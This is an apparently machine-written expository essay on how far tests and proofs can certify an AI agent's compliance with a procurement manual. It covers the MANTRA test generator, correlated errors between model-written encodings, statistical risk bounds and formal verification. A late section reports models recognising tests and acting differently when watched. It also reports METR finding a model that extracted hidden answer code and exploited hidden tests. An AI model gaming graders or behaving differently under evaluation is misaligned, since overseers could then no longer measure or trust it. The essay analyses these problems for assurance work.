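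$$\Phi^{\text{fwd}} = \Phi(C)\,\land\,\Phi_{\text{bg}}(W)\,\land\,\Phi_{\text{post}}(W)\,\land\,\neg\Phi_{\text{pre}}(W)$$

with the starting state fixed to the facts of the scenario. In words, the solver looks for a trace that passes every check and uses the unnamed tools properly, but calls at least one named tool when its precondition doesn't hold.

In an early version of Maya's test, the checks required an inventory check and a picker assignment but did not put them in order. The solver returned Trace B, in which the agent assigns the picker first and checks the inventory second. Both required calls occur, so the trace passes, but nobody has checked the inventory when the first call happens. MANTRA then added `precedes(check inventory, assign picker)`, which the solver sees as

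$$\bigvee_{0\le i<j<h}\bigl(t_i = \text{check inventory} \,\land\, t_j = \text{assign picker}\bigr)$$

Anand and colleagues write that the new check removes the inconsistency. It does exclude Trace B, but the formulas as printed should still allow another inconsistent trace. If the agent assigns a picker, checks the inventory and assigns a picker again, the trace passes the new check but violates the precondition at its first step. Running the forward query again should return this trace, unless some other check limits the agent to one assignment. Adding the `after` check instead would have excluded both traces.

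### Repairs and the backward audit

A conflict shows that the two encodings differ, but not which of them is wrong, so a language model acting as judge decides. It first looks at the conflicting traces from all four scenarios of a sample, because the scenarios share a world model and the conflicts may have a common cause, such as a missing precondition. If it finds one, it proposes a single repair to the world model. It then treats any remaining conflicts as possible faults in the checks of individual scenarios. The judge can only choose from a fixed set of typed edits. Ordinary code applies the edit and recompiles the constraints before the solver runs again. MANTRA allows at most five rounds of repair.

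The forward query mostly finds checks that are too loose. To find checks that are too strict, MANTRA takes each check $c_j$ in turn and runs a backward query:

$$\Phi^{\text{bwd}}_{j} = \Phi(W)\,\land\,\bigwedge_{k\ne j}\Phi(c_k)\,\land\,\neg\Phi(c_j)$$

Here the solver searches for a trace that the world model allows and that fails only $c_j$. For example, if the checks for Maya's order banned a second look at the inventory, the solver could return a trace in which the agent looks twice, and the judge would decide whether to remove the ban.

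The audit depends more on the judge, a language model, than the formula suggests. Two of the published airline tests each have only one check, that the agent looks up a customer's details. The empty trace satisfies the world model but fails that check, so the backward query has a solution for both tests. Both are still in the final suite, so a test can pass the audit even when the solver finds a solution. In cases like these, the language model must have considered the check justified.

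### What the process produced

Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases from manuals in six domains. Three of the manuals are the airline, retail and telecom policies from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The others are an invented company operations manual, an airline cabin-safety handbook of 16,644 words, and a fan-written guide to playing a doctor in the video game Sneaky Sasquatch. The automatic process validated 297 cases (42%), and the researchers kept 285 of these after inspection.

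The researchers discarded the unresolved conflicts, which MANTRA would otherwise pass to a human reviewer. These conflicts arose mainly where the manual was ambiguous, so the finished suite probably favours passages that are easy to translate the same way twice. An agent's score therefore shows less about passages that two careful readers might interpret differently.

The yield also depends on which model writes the tests. GPT-5.4 wrote all the published ones. Anand and colleagues also tried Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, and in one run only 11 of 48 scenarios passed validation after 13 rounds of repair. Two other open models often failed to write encodings that MANTRA could parse.

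The inspection found several faults that the solver had missed. One test required the agent to give a diabetic patient cookies. The sampled passage gives cookies as an example of food high in glucose, but another part of the guide lists corn, yogurt, cake and other choices. Some checks required an exact string, so an agent that wrote "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" in a delivery address would fail. Some airline checks used city names where the booking tool expects airport codes. Other checks allowed only one run of a mineral test, although the guide sets no such limit. Anand and colleagues fixed or removed the faulty tests, and describe the faults as engineering problems rather than flaws in the method.

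One requirement could not be expressed in the check language. The cabin-safety handbook says not to tell passengers about a bomb threat, and the agent has a tool for making announcements. A check could ban all announcements, which would be too broad, or one exact sentence, which would be useless.

Other ways of generating tests catch different faults. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, describe a system from the software company SAP that extracts the five most important rules from a policy and writes requests designed to tempt the agent into breaking them, alone or in combination. Five rules give at most 32 combinations. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a delivered water bottle for a hoodie, which the retail policy forbids, so a correct agent must refuse. EDGEGEN runs database queries to confirm that the facts behind the task are real, and checks that the available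 tools and data permit the expected response. It has no second encoding of the policy. Its checks are good at catching invented order numbers and impossible tasks, which a comparison of two logical encodings may miss. Abichandani and colleagues state that these checks don't guarantee that the extracted rules are semantically correct.

### How six agents did

Anand and colleagues ran each of the 285 tasks five times on six models: Qwen3, Qwen3.6, GPT-OSS, Gemma4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The first four are open models with between 8 and 36 billion parameters, and the other two are their makers' cheaper products. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest agents, although the paper describes all six as frontier agents.

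No model came close to full compliance, and even the better ones were inconsistent. On the telecom tasks, GPT-5.4-mini passed 56.8% of single attempts. It passed at least one of five attempts on 71.0% of the tasks but all five on only 45.2%, so a pass on one attempt doesn't reliably predict a pass on the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed fewer single attempts (49.7%) but also passed all five on 45.2% of the tasks. With only 31 telecom tasks, the margins of error on these figures are about 16 to 18 percentage points, too large to tell which model is better.

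The checks are specific enough to show how the agents failed. The evaluation recorded about 10,900 failed checks:

| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| A required call never happened | 58% |
| A forbidden call happened | 20% |
| The call that an ordering rule refers to never happened | 18% |
| Both calls happened, in the wrong order | 2% |
| Every permitted alternative failed | 1% |

The calls agents missed most often were lookups. On the operations tasks, they skipped a required inventory check 449 times. Forbidden purchase orders caused 178 failures. In the three τ²-bench domains, agents wrongly handed the customer to a human 224 times.

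Trace B, which has both steps but in the wrong order, is therefore a rare type of failure in these results. Leaving out the inventory check was much more common. But these figures are shares of failed checks rather than failed runs, and one omission can fail several checks. An agent that never checks Maya's inventory fails the check for that required call and may also fail a rule about its order. An agent that replies in text without using any tool fails the check for every required call. Such empty traces made up 21% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on cabin safety.

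In one retail task, the customer asks to swap an item in an order and charge the difference to a card. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, changed nothing because the order could no longer be modified, and passed all five attempts. Qwen3 and Gemma4 looked up the order, immediately tried to change it, and failed all five. A grader that compared only final states might also have caught this error, but it could not have shown which lookups the agents skipped.

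Anand and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.6 did best on the airline and retail tasks because it reads before it writes. On those tasks, it never changed a record before making at least one lookup. But neither did Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemma4 on the retail tasks, so this habit alone cannot explain the lead. The number of lookups fits better, since Qwen3.6 averaged 4.13 lookups per retail run it passed, while the other models averaged between 1.84 and 2.56.

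### What "validated" means

A test is forward-validated if the solver has found no trace of 16 steps or fewer that passes all the checks but calls a tool named in them when the world model's precondition for that tool is not met. Within that step limit, the two encodings agree on the preconditions of those tools. This property is precise and useful, but weaker than agreement about the passage.

Suppose the checks for Maya's monitor didn't mention purchase orders. An agent could then assign the picker correctly, order an unneeded second monitor, and still pass. The world model forbids that order because the item is in stock. But since the checks don't mention the purchase-order tool, the tool falls into $\Phi_{\text{bg}}$, and the forward query covers only traces that use the tool properly. The solver would never return the bad trace, and the missing prohibition would go unnoticed.

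Similarly, a duty missing from the checks can go undetected. The operations manual requires a "signature required" tag on hardware worth more than $2,000. If the model wrote no check for the tag, an agent that didn't add the tag would still satisfy the world model, which never requires a tool call. The solver can reveal a missing duty only when the duty is also a precondition of a tool named in the checks, as the inventory check was in Maya's case.

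The comparison also covers only the sampled passage. The agent receives the whole manual, but both encodings come from a few chunks of it. In the cookies case, the document graph linked the passage on diabetes to the list of foods, but the sample did not include the list, so the two encodings could agree and still omit those foods.

None of this affects the grading, which is exact. If a trace fails the check `call(check inventory)`, the agent did not make that call. Whether the manual required the call is a separate question, and confidence in the answer depends on how strongly agreement between the encodings suggests that they are correct.

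### Are the encodings independent?

If two people independently translate a contract into a formula and get the same result, their agreement is some evidence that they read the contract correctly. That evidence is weaker if they had the same teacher, and very weak if one person did both translations on different days.

GPT-5.4 wrote both of MANTRA's encodings from the same chunks and the same list of tools. It also judged the conflicts between them, and each repair brought one encoding closer to the other. If it resolved a conflict by changing correct checks to match a faulty world model, the error would remain.

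The encodings can also share a choice that was made before either was written. The printed world models record stock as a single yes-or-no fact, which the scenario fixes in advance. For Maya's order of five monitors when three are on the shelf, the two readings of "out of stock" give different answers, but a model that sets the fact to "in stock" has already chosen one of them. The solver then compares two encodings that both start from that choice.

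Software engineers tried this approach decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. Some researchers applied the idea to specifications. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that compared two independent formal specifications mathematically before anyone wrote the programs. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in different languages, but one person had written all three, so their independence was "syntactic only". MANTRA is closer to the second arrangement, since one model writes in two formal languages.

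Knight and Leveson's own experiment, published in 1986, tested whether separately written programs fail separately. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. If program $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of inputs and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is

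$$P_{\text{more}} = 1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j)$$

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that this predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs, but there were 1,255. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, but the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. For example, the programmers had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one of them forgot the case in which the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the common faults to ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier project had already used and corrected.

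The result concerned one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson said that it might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that the method fails. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed the work. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

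*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. If the programs had failed independently, 115 coincident failures would have been expected in a million inputs, but 429 occurred. When the task called for the smallest circle around three points, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Another group of faults came from an ambiguity in how the specification compares angles.

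Using a different vendor's agent helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each (calculated from the published totals), and no group had more than 419. This pattern suggests that voting removed the unusual errors and that nearly all the remaining failures came from one shared mistake.

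Studies of language models answering questions support the same conclusion. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked among the wrong options at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree substantially more often than that, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. The errors of more accurate models were also more strongly correlated, so replacing both authors with better models would reduce the number of mistakes but might make the remaining ones harder to find by comparing their work.

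*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example closer to policy work. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that such agreement depends partly on the number of possible answers and how attractive the wrong ones are. A formal encoding can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so the 87% figure should not be applied to MANTRA. But an ambiguous clause may have only two or three plausible readings, and most models may prefer the same one.

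The comparison is still useful when the encodings share errors. If the solver finds a conflict, at least one encoding is wrong or the passage is unclear, however closely the encodings are related. But if the encodings tend to share errors, finding no conflict is weaker evidence that they are correct. Suppose a model misreads a requirement with probability $e$ when it writes the checks, and repeats the misreading in the world model with probability $s$. Out of $N$ requirements, about $N \cdot e \cdot s$ shared errors will go undetected. If $N = 100$ and $e = 0.1$, that is about one error when $s$ is 0.1 and six when $s$ is 0.6. Nobody has measured $s$ for MANTRA.

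The best available evidence is an inspection by Anand and colleagues themselves, who read all the automatically validated tests and report finding none in which the model had hallucinated the same thing in both encodings. But this finding covers only invented content. An omission shared by both encodings is harder to notice because there is no text to question.

One of their published tests seems to contain such an omission. Priya Nand needs a laptop worth $2,150, and her request doesn't say whether it is in stock. The test checks that the agent assigns a picker and sets the delivery options, but not that it checks the inventory. In the world model, assigning a picker requires only that the laptop be in stock. The model declares a variable for whether anyone has checked, but no tool uses that variable. An agent can therefore pass without checking the inventory, the same fault the solver caught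 in Maya's test. The sampled passage only implies this step ("if the requested hardware is 'In-Stock'"), so the test is arguably faithful to the text. In that case the suite is inconsistent, because other operations tests fail agents for skipping the same check.

Another published example comes from the video-game guide. The request is to give a patient, Lena Cross, eye drops for an irritation, but an inspection reveals a faint glow, which the guide lists as a sign of radiation poisoning. The printed passage prescribes anti-radiation medication, but the check requires bed rest. This may be a misprint in the paper. If the test passed validation as printed, the world model must have either contained the same error or left the choice of medicine open, because a correct precondition would have produced a conflict.

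Two examples aren't enough to estimate how often the agreement is misleading. To estimate that, people who have seen neither encoding could use the whole manual to write their own checks for a random sample of the validated tests. The share of tests where their checks differed in substance from MANTRA's would be the estimate. Inspecting finished tests takes less work, but a reader who starts from a plausible list of checks may not notice that one is missing.

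## Why neither tests nor proofs cover every run

Even if the company's formal rules matched the procurement manual exactly, premise 2 would still require either evidence covering every run or a valid risk bound. Random testing can provide a bound, though usually a weaker one than people expect. A proof can cover every run if someone can state the right theorem and prove it.

### What a clean record is worth

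Assume that requests arrive at random from a fixed mix of work, and that the agent breaks a rule in a share $p$ of runs. The probability that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above $p_{\max}$, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the tests.

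| Clean independent runs | Violation rate at most (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 114 | 2.6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 3 million | 1 in a million |

The second row comes from *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026), which examined an agent on 114 simulated telecom tasks with four runs each. None of the 456 runs broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message. Huang treats each task as one independent unit, which gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the violation rate. Counting every run separately would lower the bound to about 0.66%, which Huang calls optimistic.

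To see why, let $q$ be the probability of a violation on a particular task, so that $p$ is the average of $q$ over tasks. With $n$ tasks and $m$ runs of each,

$$(1-p)^{nm} \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all clean}) = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[(1-q)^m]\bigr)^n \;\le\; (1-p)^n$$

If every task is equally risky, repeating a task is as informative as running a new one, and the left side is exact. The right side is exact if each task produces a violation either always or never, since repeats then add nothing. Real tasks are somewhere in between, and because nobody knows where, only the bound based on the 114 tasks is safe.

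A single violation among the 114 tasks would also raise the bound from 2.6% to about 4.1%. The company couldn't claim 2.6% again by editing the prompt and rerunning the failed task, because the edited prompt makes a new deployment with no test record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bug fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that only another long period without failures gives confidence that it hasn't.

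An agent can seem more reliable than it is at following a rule that seldom applies. If only 10 of the 114 tasks involve an out-of-stock item, a clean record on the legacy portal shows only that the agent fails to follow the rule for such items in at most 26% of the cases where the rule applies.

### Adding the risks of separate rules

A claim about the whole manual needs a bound on breaking any of its rules. Suppose separate tests show that the agent breaks rule $j$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_j$, at confidence $1-\delta_j$. Huang combines such results by adding both the risks and the chances of error:

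$$\Pr(\text{any rule broken}) \le \sum_j \varepsilon_j \quad\text{at confidence at least}\quad 1-\sum_j \delta_j$$

This holds however the violations are related, so an assessor who has only the separate bounds can always use it. But the combined bound weakens quickly as rules are added. If 20 rules are each tested on a separate suite of 114 tasks and no violations are found, the risk bounds add up to 52%, and the overall confidence falls to zero because the 20 error chances of 5% add up to 100%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the assessor could hold each bound to 99.75% confidence, but each bound would then rise to 5.1% and the total would exceed 100%.

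Checking all 20 rules on the same 114 runs avoids the problem. If no run breaks any rule, the 2.6% bound applies to the chance of breaking at least one of the 20. With separate suites, an assessor who has the raw results can calculate a joint bound of about 2.6%, provided that the suites are independent samples of the same work and none shows a violation, but this takes 2,280 runs.

The event also has to be the right one. Let $V$ be a violation and $F$ a failure on a final-state grader. Then

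$$\Pr(V) \le \Pr(F) + \Pr(V \text{ and not } F)$$

Trace B, where the agent assigned the picker before checking the inventory, belongs in the second term. More runs with the same grader tighten the bound on the first term but leave the second unknown. Huang shows that bounding bad outcomes alone does not bound violations.

If the violation rate is $p$ and a check catches only a share $d$ of violations, a clean record bounds the rate of detected violations, $pd$. If someone has measured $d$, the assessor can divide that bound by $d$ to get a bound on $p$. With $d = 0.6$, a bound of 2.6% becomes 4.3%.

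### How low testing can go

Aircraft software may be required to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a tester running one copy of such a system would wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't make testing practical either. Extrapolating the trend in one experimental program's failure rate, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

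Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure should expect it to survive another $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Without a strong prior belief that a system is reliable, 1,000 hours of operation without failure imply a 50% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of none in the next million. A stronger conclusion requires a strong prior belief, which a supplier's good history rarely justifies. By a similar calculation, eight successful products out of eight would give the ninth a 90% chance of meeting the same standard. IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, recognises that such testing can hardly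 demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These arguments apply less directly to office agents. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time in their example drops to 31.7 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and to 16 days for one input a month. They set this exception aside because they were writing about real-time control, but it applies to a purchasing agent. If a simulated purchase takes a minute and the company runs 100 at a time, three million runs take about three weeks.

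It is harder to find three million realistic requests and to judge each run reliably. The MANTRA suite has 285 tasks. If they were a random sample of real work, an agent that passed them all would have a failure rate bounded at about 1%. But they aren't a random sample, because a language model wrote them to cover the manual evenly.

Whether 1% or 0.1% is good enough depends on volume. At 0.1%, a company that places 50,000 orders a year could have up to 50 violations.

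### Estimating rare violations with fewer runs

Statisticians have long had ways to estimate the probability of rare events without waiting for them to happen, and researchers are now adapting these methods to language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that running a model once per request can miss harmful answers that appear over many runs. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

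The automatic judge may have flagged some of those answers by mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests if each request were answered 10,000 times. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge made fewer false flags than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

To avoid so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, sample from this altered model $q$, and weight each answer $x_i$ by how much likelier or less likely it was under the original model $p$:

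$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording of Maya's request may therefore not hold for another.

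*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, down to one in a billion. Estimating a probability that small to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 billion runs. The paper's method trains a modified copy of the model to produce the event, then reweights its outputs in the same way. For the rarest events on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Training the copy takes extra compute. The events had to be simple enough to check, such as a given word fragment appearing in a short text, and the models were small. The method also treats the request as fixed, so it doesn't estimate the risk across a company's whole workload.

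Neither method gives an upper bound on risk. Suppose an agent skips the inventory check at random in one run in a million, and skips it because a customer claims to have checked already in one run in 10,000. A modified model that has learned to produce only the random skips will generate many violations, all with similar weights, and an estimate near one in a million. The sample will contain no sign that the true rate is about 100 times higher. Yang and colleagues warn that their measure of stability can look good while the method misses whole groups of failures.

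Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, instead split a rare event into nested stages and multiply the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. Five stages at 10% each reach one in 100,000, for which they estimate that the classical version of this method needs about 100,000 samples instead of 10 million. Their method comes with a guarantee, under stated assumptions, which limits how far the estimate $\hat P$ can overshoot the true probability $P$:

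$$\Pr\bigl(\hat{P} \ge P/\alpha\bigr) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the true risk is probably at least a twentieth of the estimate. This is a lower bound on the risk, as Huang points out, but a certificate requires an upper bound.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test to the worst that a much larger number of requests would produce. Its forecasts depend on the test requests resembling later ones, and it suggests drawing the test requests from past usage or small trials.

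### When the tests stop describing the work

Every bound so far assumes that test runs and real runs come from the same mix. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment. Suppose 10% of next month's requests are of a kind that the tests never included. With a 2.6% bound on the other 90%, the most that anyone can claim is

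$$0.9 \times 2.6\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 12.3\%$$

Hostile requests are harder to cover with tests, because an attacker doesn't choose them at random. A trick that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once if the attacker tries it 1,000 times, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better. Huang therefore treats attacks as a separate distribution from ordinary requests, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the other without a further argument. A result such as "no violation in 300 attempted attacks" is useful, but it covers only attacks chosen in the same way.

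Some models can also tell when they are being tested. A clean record then puts an upper bound on the violation rate in tests, but the rate in real use may differ. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that tests can underestimate or overestimate the real rate. A model may behave well in a test because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. An agent that thinks a warehouse is simulated might skip a check it would make in a real one.

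Signs that models recognize tests are widespread. In a June 2026 report on its Claude Mythos 5 model, Anthropic described rates of test awareness and of reasoning about being graded as significant, and said that the model didn't always state this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models. The classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with scores above 0.7 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. These scores are modest, and the classifier may partly pick up differences in style between the two sets of prompts. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

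A model that recognises a test may not act differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments across 37 open models, argues that safety claims should state which kind of awareness was measured. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour, and another in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1% between the situations compared. A gap of one percentage point wouldn't matter for many purposes, but a company that wants to claim a violation rate below 0.1% can't ignore it, because it is ten times that limit.

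An agent can also attack the scoring. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored these runs:

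| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. These were tests of capability, but compliance tests have the same weakness. If an agent can identify an inventory check as the graded step, it can run the check, ignore the result and pass.

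METR's standard practice is to count detected cheating as failure, but this doesn't account for cheating that nobody detects. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to hide them. The share $d$ of violations that the check catches in the earlier formula would then depend on the agent, and it could be lowest for the most capable agents.

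A company can avoid part of this problem by grading a random sample of finished runs from ordinary work, where the agent has no special test environment to recognise. If 299 randomly sampled purchases from last quarter are all clean, the company can be 95% confident that the violation rate for that quarter was at most about 1%. The sample also reflects the real mix of requests, including any attacks. This method still needs a reliable check of each trace, and it can't be used before the agent is deployed. The result is also weak evidence about next quarter if the requests or the attackers change.

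### What Rice's theorem rules out

Proof seems to avoid the need for sampling, but people often object that Rice's theorem rules it out. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none.

A version of the argument applies to Maya's case. Suppose a checker could tell, for any agent program, whether it might ever assign a picker without checking the inventory. For any program $P$, we can write an agent that first runs $P$ in isolation and then assigns a picker without checking. This agent breaks the rule if and only if $P$ finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed is impossible.

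The theorem rules out a single method that always gives a correct answer for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, and they regularly do. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", as long as its definite answers are right.

Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out certifying Maya's agent if the company stops every run after a fixed number of steps and limits the length of each message and tool result. There are then finitely many possible runs, and a program could in principle examine them all. MANTRA's solver did something like this for abstract traces of up to 16 calls.

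### Why large networks resist proof

What stops them is partly size. Yang and colleagues write the probability that a rare event eventually occurs, given the text $y_{1:\ell}$ produced so far, as

$$g(y_{1:\ell}) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid y_{1:\ell})\; g(y_{1:\ell}\,u)$$

where the sum runs over every word fragment $u$ that the model could produce next. GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, chooses among 50,257 fragments at each step, so it can produce about $10^{47}$ different texts of only ten fragments. An agent's run may contain many thousands, and an exact calculation would have to repeat this for every possible request.

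Mathematical shortcuts exist, but they have mostly worked on smaller systems and simpler properties. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even basic properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. They still proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later tools have handled much larger image classifiers, mainly for properties such as "no small change to this picture changes its label". Proofs of that kind cover only inputs close to a given one, not everything a customer might write.

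It is also hard to find a suitable theorem to prove, even for the rule about Maya's picker, which concerns only the order of tool calls. A language model normally gives every word fragment some positive probability at each step. Unless the software that picks the next fragment removes the unlikely ones, Trace B is always possible, and the theorem "this model never produces Trace B" is false. The company would instead have to prove that the probability of Trace B is small for requests drawn from a stated distribution, but nobody has a mathematical description of what employees will ask for next year. For a rule such as the ban on subjective comments, there is also no exact definition of the violation whose probability must be bounded.

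Littlewood and Strigini raised two general objections to proof in 1993. First, proofs can contain errors, and finding an error doesn't reveal whether the true failure rate is high or low. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem, and programs that check proofs have since done so. Second, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match reality. A bridge builder can allow for such a mismatch by making the bridge stronger than the calculation requires, but there is no obvious way to do the same for software.

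They thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that no such proofs existed yet. Engineers have since produced machine-checked proofs for the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. But both have precise specifications, and neither has to interpret ordinary language, such as an employee's email.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

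Some researchers want to build the missing descriptions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others propose systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, since the world model may include uncertainty.

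They mainly argue that testing can't rule out failures in situations nobody tried, and that very capable or safety-critical systems need the quantitative guarantees society expects of other dangerous technology. They also see ways to make large networks easier to verify. The verifier might check a plan or a small control program that a large network proposes, without analysing the network itself. AI systems could also help people write the world models and the proofs.

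In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, while the threats that worry people most involve biology, human behaviour and other processes that nobody can model or measure in enough detail. He doubts that AI will remove this obstacle soon enough to help. His objection is close to the second one from 1993, applied to a much larger environment.

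Supporters can reply that a world model needn't be accurate in every detail if it allows for everything that might plausibly happen, because a proof that covers all those possibilities covers the real one. Whether this works depends on how much the model must allow for. In Maya's case, a cautious model would allow for errors in the inventory database. But then the verifier can't prove that any plan sends a picker to a shelf that really holds a monitor, so it blocks every assignment. If the company adds the assumption that the database is right, the proofs succeed, but the guarantee holds only if that assumption is true. Dickson's objection is strongest where nobody can find believable assumptions that rule out enough possibilities to permit useful work.

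By 2026, proofs had become much easier to produce. The Lean-checked rules that Bhat and colleagues generated for a telecom policy are a small example. Specifications have improved less. Dantas and colleagues call them the bottleneck and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of machine translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They found no approach to verifying agents' plans that approves every safe plan and no unsafe ones, scales to realistic tasks, keeps its formal terms tied to their real meaning, and leaves the agent useful. Most of the evidence is thin, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty grade.

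The three-part scheme works now where the relevant world is small and its designers control it, as with a gate on tool calls. The gate's world model is a log of earlier calls and results, and its specification is one formal rule. The proof covers the gate's short program but not the neural network that makes the calls.

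## Blocking forbidden actions before they happen

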